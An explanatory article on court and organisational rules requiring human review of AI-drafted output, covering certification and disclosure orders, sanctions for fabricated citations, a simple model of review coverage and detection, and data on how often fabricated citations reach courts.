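# Rules requiring human review of AI output, and whether people follow them

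## What does a rule requiring human review of AI output ask people to do?

A review rule is an organisation's requirement that a person check AI output before anyone uses, publishes, signs or files it. Courts, newsrooms, scientific journals, hospitals, companies and public bodies have adopted such rules, largely because language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) sometimes invent facts, quotations and sources in fluent prose. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded reviewers, notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and to detect and address anomalies.

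Such a rule failed in *Doe v. The University of North Carolina System* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina ordered a plaintiff's lawyers to explain briefs that cited two apparently non-existent cases and quoted passages missing from real ones. The lawyers had signed certificates stating that they had verified every statement and citation, according to the ruling that Reason reprinted in *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge*. One lawyer had pasted in paragraphs from two consulting lawyers without looking up the authorities. The other had checked that his cases existed but had not checked the quotations.

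### The parts of a review rule

Court rules are the easiest to analyze because courts publish them and usually deal with breaches in public. Many are standing orders, which are a judge's general instructions for every case before that judge. A complete rule specifies which outputs it covers, who must check them, what source they must be checked against, what proof the checker must keep, and what happens after a breach.

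Some rules cover only text that AI drafted, while others cover the whole filing. The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires review of language that AI drafted, even if a human edited it later. The North Carolina order covers every statement and citation in a filing, whether a person or AI wrote it. A rule limited to AI-drafted text works only if the signer knows which passages AI drafted, and the lawyer in *Doe* who took over other people's paragraphs apparently did not. The Colorado order reduces this problem by requiring everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit posted a rule in November 2026 that focuses on the material AI is most likely to make up. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations,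 as Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

Under the North Carolina order, a lawyer or a paralegal working at the lawyer's direction must do the checking, and a software check is not enough. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) describes *Smith v. Polk Co.*, an August 2026 ruling from the same court, in which a lawyer had run her briefs through a LexisNexis program and fixed any error that looked alarming. The court held that this fell short of the verification by a person that its order required, but it only warned her.

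Some rules also name the source to check against. Yeary (2026), who surveyed judges' AI orders for a litigation blog, quotes one from Judge Olvera in Texas that requires a person to check AI-drafted language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". Print reporters are the bound volumes of published decisions. Asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's output would not satisfy the order. Naming a source doesn't specify how closely the checker must read it. In *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn Newtown*, another August 2026 ruling that Berman describes, a lawyer had run every case in his brief through Lexis to confirm that it existed and that he had cited it correctly, but he had not adequately checked the page references or the quotations. The court fined him $3,500, referred him to a grievance committee and wrote that lawyers must at a minimum read the cases they cite.

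Often the only proof of review is a sign-off, a record that a named person approved the output and took responsibility for it. The *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), a form from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, also has the signer tick a box to say whether they personally reviewed the filing, then describe the steps taken to verify the authorities and factual assertions. Magistrate Judge Kang in California requires more records, according to Yeary, because parties must keep track of which text AI generated and which prompts they typed. Kang's order does not require anyone to certify that a human proofread the result.

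Penalties vary widely. From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, affirm or dismiss the appeal, impose a fine, or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) has charged $500 for each fabricated citation (a reference to something that does not exist) and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law.

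### Bans, disclosure rules, certifications and general duties

People often speak of "AI rules" as though they all required checking. Four kinds are in common use, and they ask for different things:

- A ban forbids the tool. Under the *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, nobody may use AI to prepare a filing, though the order exempts information from search engines.
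- A disclosure rule requires people to state that they used AI, whether or not anyone checked the output. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas wants that statement on the first page of a brief, under a set heading.
- A certification is a signed statement that someone checked the output or, in some versions, that nobody used AI. The Colorado order requires signers to certify that a human reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy and that the citations refer to real authorities.
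- A general duty of accuracy does not mention AI. Oregon's procedural rules treat a lawyer's signature as a certificate that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the positions in the document.

Of the AI-specific rules, only those that make lawyers certify that they

 checked a filing require anyone to look anything up. A lawyer can obey a disclosure rule by reporting the use of a chatbot and filing its draft unread. A lawyer who obeys a ban may still copy an invented case from someone who used a chatbot.

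Actual orders combine different kinds of rule. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks court orders on AI, says the North Carolina order bans AI in legal research, except for the AI inside four named legal databases, and requires a certification that someone has verified every statement and citation. This combination confused one of the lawyers in *Doe*, who wrote afterwards that he had truthfully certified that he did not use AI to write the brief. The judge replied that he had certified something different. The order required a lawyer or paralegal to check each authority, and nobody had.

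Some judges see no need for an AI rule. One order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, headed *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, requires people who use AI to comply with the existing rules, chiefly Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies that it rests on an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances.

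### What "compliance" can mean

If a law firm reports that its staff complied with a review rule, it may mean that every form was signed, that someone checked the output, or that the checking found the errors. Staff can sign a form without checking the output, check the output without signing the form, or check it and still miss errors.

A document can be sound even if its certificate is missing. In *Mayar v. Department of State*, a 2025 case that Ropes & Gray summarise, plaintiffs without a lawyer used AI to translate parts of a motion and left out the certificate. The judge refused the government's request to strike the motion, because the certificate was meant to protect the court from fictitious citations and the plaintiffs had used AI only for translation.

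More often, people record a review as done but do little or no checking, which is called nominal review. Judges have begun to punish it explicitly. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* reports on a case in which local counsel had served as a "rubberstamp" for filings that other lawyers drafted. The court disqualified the local counsel and fined them $1,000 each, and it fined the drafters $2,500 and $3,500.

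People can check AI output and still miss errors. Lawyers in a New York case told the court that lead counsel had looked up the cited decisions in LexisNexis and confirmed that they were real and relevant, but that nobody had compared the quotations with the opinions word for word. *Reminder* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes their explanation. The judge in *Doe* would not call this a check, because in his view a lawyer has not "checked" a case without verifying that it contains the quotation or supports the point at issue. That is a sensible standard for a court to enforce. When measuring compliance, though, it helps to record whether people checked separately from whether they caught the errors, because staff who skip the check need a different remedy from staff who check the wrong thing.

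### Coverage, detection rate and the errors that remain

Two quantities describe what happens under a review rule. Coverage, written *c*, is the share of outputs that someone actually checks. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of errors found in the outputs that are checked. Let *E* be the number of errors before review. If the errors are spread evenly, the checked outputs contain *cE* of them, and the reviewers find *d* of those, or *cdE*. Provided that they correct what they find and add no new mistakes, the number left is

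E(1 − cd).

Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, coverage is 0.6 and the detection rate is 0.5. Reviewers check 600 drafts, which contain 30 of the errors, and find 15. They miss the other 15, and the 400 unchecked drafts contain 20 more. The formula doesn't include the number of signatures, so 35 errors remain even though all 1,000 drafts are signed.

Because *c* and *d* multiply, review cannot remove a larger share of the errors than the smaller of the two. In the example, raising only coverage to 100% would still leave 25 errors, and raising only the detection rate to 100% would leave 20. To remove 90% of the errors, both numbers must be at least 0.9, and at least one must be higher.

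The detection rate also depends on the kind of error, so a single figure for "accuracy of review" may not show that nobody is checking for one kind. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors are non-existent cases and 30 are invented quotations. If the staff check every draft but confirm only that each case exists, they can find all 20 non-existent cases and still miss all 30 quotations, which puts *d* at 0.4. The New York lawyers did this kind of check.

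The formula treats *E* as fixed, but AI makes drafts easier to produce and so tends to raise their number. Naito models this with a coverage ratio, the reviewer time available divided by the time needed to review everything properly. If each of the 1,000 drafts needs half an hour and the staff have 300 hours, the ratio is 0.6. When the ratio is below one, reviewers must skip some outputs or read them less carefully, which can lower *c*, *d* or both. If the drafts double to 2,000, with 100 errors, and the staff still have 300 hours and spend half an hour on each draft they review, coverage drops to 0.3. Doubling the output then more than doubles the errors that remain, from 35 to 85. Naito presents the capacity limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and these figures are only illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies wherever volume grows and reviewing hours do not.

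An organisation usually sees only the errors that its reviewers catch, which number 15 in the first example. It would also see 15 if the drafts had contained only 15 errors and the reviewers had caught them all. A low count of caught errors is therefore weak evidence of good drafts, and a count of sign-offs gives no information about either *c* or *d*.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can lower coverage, when people skip the check because the system is usually right, and detection, when they read the draft but accept its answer without forming their own judgment. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes experiments in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who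 had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have independent grounds to. They argue that the gap widens when fluency, speed and convenience replace verification. Automation bias is distinct from the time and money pressures that also discourage checking, though they often act together.

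### Why have a rule that people may not follow?

A review rule can be useful even when *c* and *d* are low, because it settles in advance who answers for an error. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held a lawyer responsible for the authorities in his brief "regardless of how they came to appear". An order posted by the Texas Courts sets out this responsibility in advance by requiring people who use generative AI to swear to a verification under penalty of perjury. They cannot later plead ignorance of misrepresentations in their filings. The lawyer in *Doe* who had relied on outside experts accepted that he could not delegate his duty to verify.

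A signature also gives a court something definite to punish. The Oregon Court of Appeals reasoned that a lawyer who signs a brief resting on invented law has submitted a false certification, so no one has to work out which program produced what. Yeary advises litigators to read the other side's certificates closely, because they can use them to challenge a filing and seek sanctions under Rule 11. An employer's policy can at least establish what should have happened. When the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in April 2026 for material invented by AI in a bankruptcy motion, it acknowledged that its own AI policies had not been followed, as Legal IT Insider reported in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

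In courts, a general duty of accuracy already covers some of what a specific review rule requires. The judge in *Barteca*, for example, derived the duty to read one's cases from Rule 11. A specific rule mostly adds precision. The North Carolina order states who must check and what they must check for, and that wording defeated the software defence in *Smith* and the "I did not use AI" defence in *Doe*. The court fined neither lawyer and discharged both orders to show cause. In *Doe*, it did so after the lawyers had published an article about their mistakes that the judge found disappointing.

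A review rule can also hold the wrong person responsible. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system without having meaningful control over it. A lawyer who signs a brief can usually look up its citations, but an employee who must approve more drafts in a day than anyone could read has less control over what they approve. If a rule punishes only the signer, the employer has little reason to give employees enough time to review.

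## What do courts require of filings drafted with AI?

Courts began to write rules about AI after *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. In May 2023 the judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to explain why he should not punish them for a filing that cited six apparently bogus decisions, complete with bogus quotations. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research. The court later fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The New York Times reported the story on 27 May, and three days later Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on generative AI, according to Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*

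Judge Starr required every lawyer and self-represented party to file a certificate when they joined a case. The signer promised either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Starr would strike the filings of anyone who didn't submit the certificate. Because people signed at the start of the case, the promise covered briefs not yet written. Many later orders instead require a statement with each filing, in which the signer vouches that any checking has already been done.

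By 8 June three more federal judges had issued orders, each with different requirements. Judge Baylson in Pennsylvania required filers to disclose any use of AI, of any kind, and to certify that they had verified each citation. Magistrate Judge Fuentes in Illinois required parties to name the tool and explain how they had used it. Judge Vaden of the Court of International Trade required parties to identify the AI-drafted passages and to certify that they had not exposed confidential business information, but neither requirement concerned accuracy.

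### Rule 11

Federal judges did not need a new rule to punish lawyers for invented cases. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every pleading, motion and other paper in a civil case. By signing, that person certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, after a reasonable inquiry:

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
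- Existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal positions.
- The factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- Any denials of fact rest on the evidence, or reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

A brief that relies on an invented case breaks the promise about existing law that Rule 11 requires, and the court can sanction the lawyer, law firm or party. Rule 26(g) imposes a similar duty for documents the two sides exchange before trial, which Rule 11 does not cover.

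Rule 11 doesn't define a reasonable inquiry or list what the signer must look up. Fuentes addressed this in his own order by stating that he presumes signers "themselves have read and analyzed all cited authorities". Where a judge hasn't stated such a presumption, a lawyer can at least try to argue that a lighter check was reasonable.

### The main forms of order

*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026) sets out a typical review certificate, which Judge Berger in Jacksonville requires at the end of every filing. The signer must certify either that nobody used generative AI to draft or prepare the filing, or that any AI-drafted language was "personally reviewed by the filer or another human for accuracy" and that the citations refer to real authorities and "accurately reflect the contents of such authority".

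That final phrase makes the certificate stricter than Colorado's, which is otherwise almost identical. The citation part of Colorado's certificate covers only whether the authorities exist, so a lawyer who had looked up every case but none of the quotations could honestly sign that part but not Berger's certificate. But her order doesn't require the filing to name the person who did the review, and a lawyer who certifies that nobody used AI doesn't have to certify anything about the citations. If a filing breaks the order, Berger may strike it without considering its substance or allowing a corrected version. Repeated failures can lead to dismissal of the claims, a default judgment or a referral to the licensing authority.

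Other judges have set different rules on who must check AI output and what they must check it against. Judge Blumenfeld in California requires filers to certify that they "reviewed the source material", as quoted by Yeary. A court in Gray County, Texas, requires a human lawyer licensed in Texas to check AI-generated information against a traditional source that does not use AI, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

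The Northern District of Texas has a district-wide disclosure rule. The first page of a brief prepared with generative AI must carry the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence", and the judge may then direct the party to identify the specific parts that AI helped to prepare. Without that direction, the reader learns only that AI had some role in the brief. Lawyers must still check the individual judge's requirements. Yeary also quotes a mandatory certification from Judge Kacsmaryk of the same district, who considers current AI tools unfit for legal briefing and invites anyone who disagrees to ask permission and explain why.

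The Western District of North Carolina's order, the one at issue in *Doe*, requires lawyers to certify both that they did not use AI for research and that the filing was checked. Even a lawyer who has never used a chatbot must therefore certify a check, whereas Berger requires only one of her two statements.

Magistrate Judge Kang's order in the Northern District of California requires parties to disclose their use of AI as well as keep records of it. A party must identify the AI tools used to draft a document's text, either in the title or caption, in a table before the body, or in a separate notice. The requirement to keep prompts is in the order's section on confidentiality. Prompts would show whether a lawyer had typed protected material into a chatbot, but they are more doubtful as proof that anyone checked the output. AI-generated evidence needs its own notice and a declaration that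 it is authentic.

### Florida's single statement

Florida's state courts tried requiring certificates but dropped them within months. In January 2026, the trial courts for Miami-Dade and Broward counties, the two largest in the state, ordered anyone who used generative AI in a filing to disclose it and certify that they had checked the filing. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* gives both texts. In Miami-Dade, the signer certified that they had independently reviewed "all factual assertions, legal authority, and citations". Broward's certificate also covered quotations, paraphrases and legal analysis.

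Several other circuits adopted their own orders, and the Supreme Court of Florida replaced them all on 28 May 2026. In *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), Chief Justice Muñiz called the local orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" of duties they had created. Under an amendment to Rule 2.515, in force since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing also represents to the court that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The amended rule lists sanctions from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, which a court may impose only after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard. Florida courts may no longer impose their own disclosure or certification requirements about AI.

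The new statement applies to more filings than the old certificates did, because it doesn't mention AI and so also binds people who didn't use it. But it covers less of each filing. The Broward certificate included facts and legal analysis, which are now covered only by the older promise that there are "good grounds" for the document. The court did not explain whether an authority is "accurately cited" when the case exists but the quotation doesn't, or when the case doesn't support the argument, so judges will probably have to decide.

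Florida's Rule 2.515 also differs from the others by making the signer vouch for the result of the checking. The Miami-Dade certificate had a lawyer vouch that someone had done the checking. In Rule 2.515, the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge" qualify the promise about good grounds but not the promise about authorities. A lawyer who checked carelessly or never checked has therefore broken that part of the rule if a cited case is invented, but not if every case is real.

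The Supreme Court of Florida governs only state courts, so a Jacksonville lawyer can file there without an AI certificate but must still attach one to filings before Judge Berger in federal court.

### The Fifth Circuit, New York and *Hessert*

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate much earlier. In November 2023 it proposed that lawyers certify either that they had used no AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed and approved the generated text, including its citations and legal analysis. Many of the lawyers who commented thought the rule unnecessary because they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The court announced in June 2024 that it would not adopt the rule, according to the UNC Law Library. Not all appeals courts agree, as the Tenth Circuit's new rule shows.

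New York's approach falls between requiring a certificate and having no rule. The New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), in force since 1 June, sets a state policy that courts should neither prohibit the use of AI to prepare court papers nor require people to disclose it when they file. Judges may still write rules for their own courtrooms, but the policy encourages them to use a model rule instead. Anyone who prepares a paper with AI must then "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. Whoever signs the paper certifies both that this review took place and that the paper is free of fabrications.

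The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) gives the reasons of the advisory committee that drafted the policy. The committee reasoned that a ban would be hard to obey because people can use AI without knowing it, and that disclosure would add nothing once someone had reviewed the paper properly. It also wanted to respect judges' power to run their own courtrooms, which may explain why New York did not follow Florida in prohibiting local rules.

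The committee's draft covered "generative AI", but the text New York adopted covers "artificial intelligence", defined broadly enough to include systems that make predictions or recommendations. If the rule required disclosure, lawyers would not know whether to report the ranking software inside a legal database. The broad definition does little harm in New York because the rule only requires signers who use AI to check the paper, which they already had to do.

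A court can probably compel disclosure of AI use. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, decided in April 2026, a plaintiff asked Judge Nina Wang of the District of Colorado to set aside her standing order on AI. He argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on work product (confidential material that lawyers and parties prepare for a case), and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang held that the arguments were "without merit".

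The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) offers more reasoning than the passage it reprints. Courts routinely require lawyers to state a brief's word count, certify that they have served it on the other side, and reveal who paid for a brief from an outside group. Judges don't normally subject such requirements to First Amendment scrutiny, and a statement about AI resembles them. That seems right for a bare statement that a filer used AI. The work-product objection is stronger against orders like Kang's, because a lawyer's prompts can reveal case strategy, and a trial judge's one-line rejection of that objection doesn't settle the question for other courts.

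### Canada, New South Wales and England

The Federal Court of Canada requires parties to declare in the first paragraph of a document if AI generated any of its content, under a notice it updated in May 2024. They need not declare a tool that only suggested changes to text a human had written, and the court has said it will not hold a declaration, by itself, against the party who makes it. The notice urges people to check AI output, but the declaration does not state that they did. In June 2023, the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba had already directed parties to indicate how they had used AI, and the Supreme Court of Yukon had asked which tool they had used and for what purpose.

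The Supreme Court of New South Wales treats evidence and argument differently. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, because these should contain a person's own knowledge. Each must also state that its author did not use generative AI for that purpose. Experts generally need the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of a report. They must then identify the AI-assisted parts and attach a record of how they used the program, including any prompts, unless the court excuses it.

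In New South Wales, lawyers may use AI for written arguments, but the author must verify in the document itself that all citations "exist", "are accurate" and "are relevant to the proceedings". The author must verify references to the evidence in a similar way, and may not rely solely on another generative AI tool to do this. A Canadian judge learns from the declaration that AI wrote part of a document, while a New South Wales judge also has the author's word that the citations are sound. The practice note exempts spelling and grammar correction, translation, ordinary search engines and dedicated legal research software, so it avoids much of the uncertainty surrounding American orders on "AI".

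Chief Justice Andrew Bell said in 2025 that he was "unapologetic" about taking a more cautious approach than other courts (Neilson, *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule*, 2025). But that November he opened a review of the note and invited lawyers to comment by 18 December (*Use of Generative AI*, 2025). The court had announced no change by 9 June 2026, when *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, still marked the note as "currently under review".

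England has been moving towards a similar division. In early 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed that litigators declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. The group was led by Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge. Formal statements of a party's case and outlines of legal argument would need no declaration if they named the lawyer taking professional responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. The interim report, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), also exempted transcription and spell checking from any declaration.

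Those were proposals for consultation, but in November 2026 a UK judge instructed expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with a related recommendation in a recent report from the council (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Northern Ireland has a practice direction on AI that applies to all its civil proceedings, according to Irish Legal News.

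### Are special orders needed?

Grossman, Grimm and Brown argued against special orders in 2023, and the New York committee and several judges have since repeated some of their arguments. The three wrote that an extra order from one judge is unlikely to deter a lawyer who is not deterred by the penalties under Rule 11. Rules of professional conduct already forbid lawyers to make false statements to a court, and a licensing body can suspend those who do. They also doubted that people could tell what the orders covered. A lawyer who corrects a brief with the writing program Grammarly, for example, may not know whether to disclose it. They expected the problem to grow as companies put language models into search engines and word processors.

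They also worried that lawyers would avoid useful tools for fear of breaking an order, and that people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose most. In *Between hype and fear*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) adds that large firms will find ways to keep using AI while small firms fall behind. She is a magistrate judge in the District of Colorado, the same court as Judge Wang, and has published guidance instead of an order. She thinks disclosure does not make a filing more reliable, and that a certificate can give false assurance while judges overlook subtler problems, such as biased framing. Neither article measures how many lawyers gave up a tool because of an order, so the chilling effect remains a plausible prediction. The added work is easier to establish, because a lawyer who appears before several judges has to read and follow several different orders.

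The New York committee accepted that the duty to file accurate papers is old, but it still recommended a model rule because some people who know about that duty don't know that chatbots invent cases. This matters most for people without lawyers, who may never have heard of the professional rules. Grossman, Grimm and Brown, who objected mainly to individual judges each writing their own rules, saw no problem with making those litigants disclose help from AI. They also supported public warnings and court-wide rules adopted after public comment.

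An explicit order may also help inside law firms. Esquire Solutions, a court reporting company, argues that compulsory disclosure reveals hidden AI use, so partners can supervise it. It also reports that many firms now attach an AI certificate to everything they file, in any court. That weakens the argument that these orders educate lawyers, because a paragraph added automatically to every document is unlikely to make anyone check the filing.

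The argument about sanctions is stronger, because a judge with a specific order, like those in *Smith* and *Doe*, doesn't have to decide whether an inquiry was reasonable. Florida's court listed sanctions expressly in Rule 2.515 "to avoid uncertainty" about judges' power to punish, though it said it was not changing the power they already had. A specific rule can make that power clear without requiring anyone to say whether they used AI. Neither side in this dispute had much data on whether such rules also reduce fabricated citations.

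The certificates that Florida replaced had an advantage. A filer in Miami-Dade had to put a sentence about verification on the document, and so had a chance to read it. Under Rule 2.515, people make the representation simply by filing, so someone without a lawyer could make it without ever seeing the words. Local courts can still address this, because the Supreme Court of Florida's order allows them to teach people about AI and warn them of the penalties for inaccurate filings.

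## Have court rules reduced fabricated citations?

The Federal Court of Canada requires parties to declare AI-generated content. Of the almost 28,000 filings it received in 2024, "only three or four" included a declaration of AI use, according to CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. Chief Justice Paul Crampton, who gave the figure, said people might not be using AI to draft, might not know about the requirement, or might be deliberately ignoring it.

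Crampton's first explanation is hard to believe. When someone at a legal conference asks who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands, he told Schmitz (2025) in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*. Those people may not use AI for Federal Court filings, and conference attendees may be keener on technology than other lawyers. But if 1% of the filings contained AI-generated content, the court should have received about 280 declarations, and the four it received would put compliance at 1.4%.

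To publicise the rule, the court posted videos on YouTube in November 2024 explaining when to declare AI use. It had received two declarations by then. The English video had just over 400 views three days later, when Schmitz (2024) reported on it in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. In that video, Justice Alan Diner explains that a lawyer who asks AI for the leading cases must declare it even after confirming that the cases exist.

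The disclosure rule clearly failed, but we can't tell from the missing declarations how many filings went unchecked. The failure still matters because the court wanted declarations to alert the other side. Diner said he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

### The Charlotin database

Most of what is known about fabricated citations comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, started in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, and some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It is not meant to include every fake citation.

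The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries as of May 2025. The total had reached 712 by 29 December, and courts had issued about 90% of those decisions that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert interviewed Charlotin for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

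The quarterly number of cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may only reflect the time it takes to find decisions. In May 2026, Charlotin described a plateau of about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, but the first quarter's count has since reached 462. He has also apparently added more than 200 decisions from earlier years during 2026. The database held 712 cases at the end of December, but subtracting the 1,390 cases in the four 2026 figures from its current total leaves 944 from earlier years. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI models and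 missing legal authority, implies almost the same number, with 939 earlier cases out of 2,203. Charlotin will probably find more decisions from recent months too, and the third quarter would need another 86 to match the first.

People without lawyers account for most of the American cases. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's download, which then listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. People without lawyers were responsible for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

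The legal research companies Lexis and Westlaw have flagged somewhat fewer cases than Charlotin. In early June 2026, Lexis had attached a warning about suspect citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Which lawyers get caught

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford policy fellow Pfefferkorn read the court orders behind 114 American cases involving lawyers, dated between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50% were solo practices and 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side submitted the faulty filing in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

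Those percentages don't establish that lawyers in small firms check less. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by solo and small practices, and she had no count of how many filings firms of each size produce. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing or attract less suspicion. Still, small firms could plausibly struggle, she suggests, because their lawyers often have heavy caseloads and little support. Some lawyers have told courts that they lacked time to check AI-generated citations.

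### Why a rising count doesn't settle the question

The number of cases in the database is the product of four things: the number of filings, the share drafted with AI, the share of those that reach the court with a fabrication, and the share of those fabrications that end up in a written decision. A review rule is meant to reduce the share of AI-drafted filings that contain fabrications. If a rule halves that share while the number of AI-drafted filings triples, and the same proportion of fabrications ends up in written decisions, the count rises by 50% even though the rule has worked. The count can also fall without anyone checking more, because models invent fewer cases.

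AI use in court filings has grown. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases. Filings may also contain more citations that could be wrong. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined 12,451 federal complaints by people without lawyers. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those that appeared to be AI-drafted had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 for those filed before ChatGPT's release. Complaints on standard forms showed no such increase.

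Whether the models have improved is less clear. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 case citations. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o release from 2024 fabricated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. The test counted a citation as fabricated only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference, so it did not count invented quotations. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so these results neither confirm nor refute Charlotin's explanation for the fall in 2026.

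Courts have probably also become better at catching fabrications. Bloomberg Law reports that judges have begun to reimburse time spent contesting AI-tainted motions, which gives opposing lawyers a financial reason to look for fabrications. But *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI disputes in federal opinions, notes that opinions cover only disputes that reach a judge and result in a written decision. If a lawyer withdraws a brief after the other side complains, there may be no decision to count.

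*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases of fabrication with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. That rate includes only fabrications that someone caught, and the 40 million include many cases in which nobody used AI. The share of AI-drafted filings that contain a fabrication could be far higher, but nobody knows how many filings are drafted with AI.

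### The comparison that would help

No published study appears to compare fabricated citations in courts with and without AI orders, or before and after a court adopted one. Comparing these courts' entries in the database would be misleading. A judge may write an order because fake citations have turned up in that courtroom, and a judge who cares enough to write one probably looks harder for them afterwards.

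A better study could use federal districts where some judges have an AI order and others do not. Many districts assign cases to judges largely at random, so the lawyers in both groups would be similar and use similar tools. Researchers would take random samples of filings from before and after the orders and look up every citation and quotation, whether or not the judge had noticed a problem. They would then compare how the number of fabricated citations per 1,000 changed in each group. If one judge's order also led lawyers to check their filings in other judges' cases, the study would understate the effect.

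Researchers would need large samples to detect whether a court order reduced fabricated citations. If one filing in 200 contained a fabrication and an order cut that to one in 400, they would need roughly 9,400 filings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Florida's rule change offers another way to test the effect of AI certificates. Since June 2026, every state court there has required the same representation about cited authorities, but previously only some circuits, including Miami-Dade and Broward, required an AI certificate. If the certificates prevented more fabrications than the new representation does, fabrications should have increased in those two circuits relative to circuits that never required a certificate.

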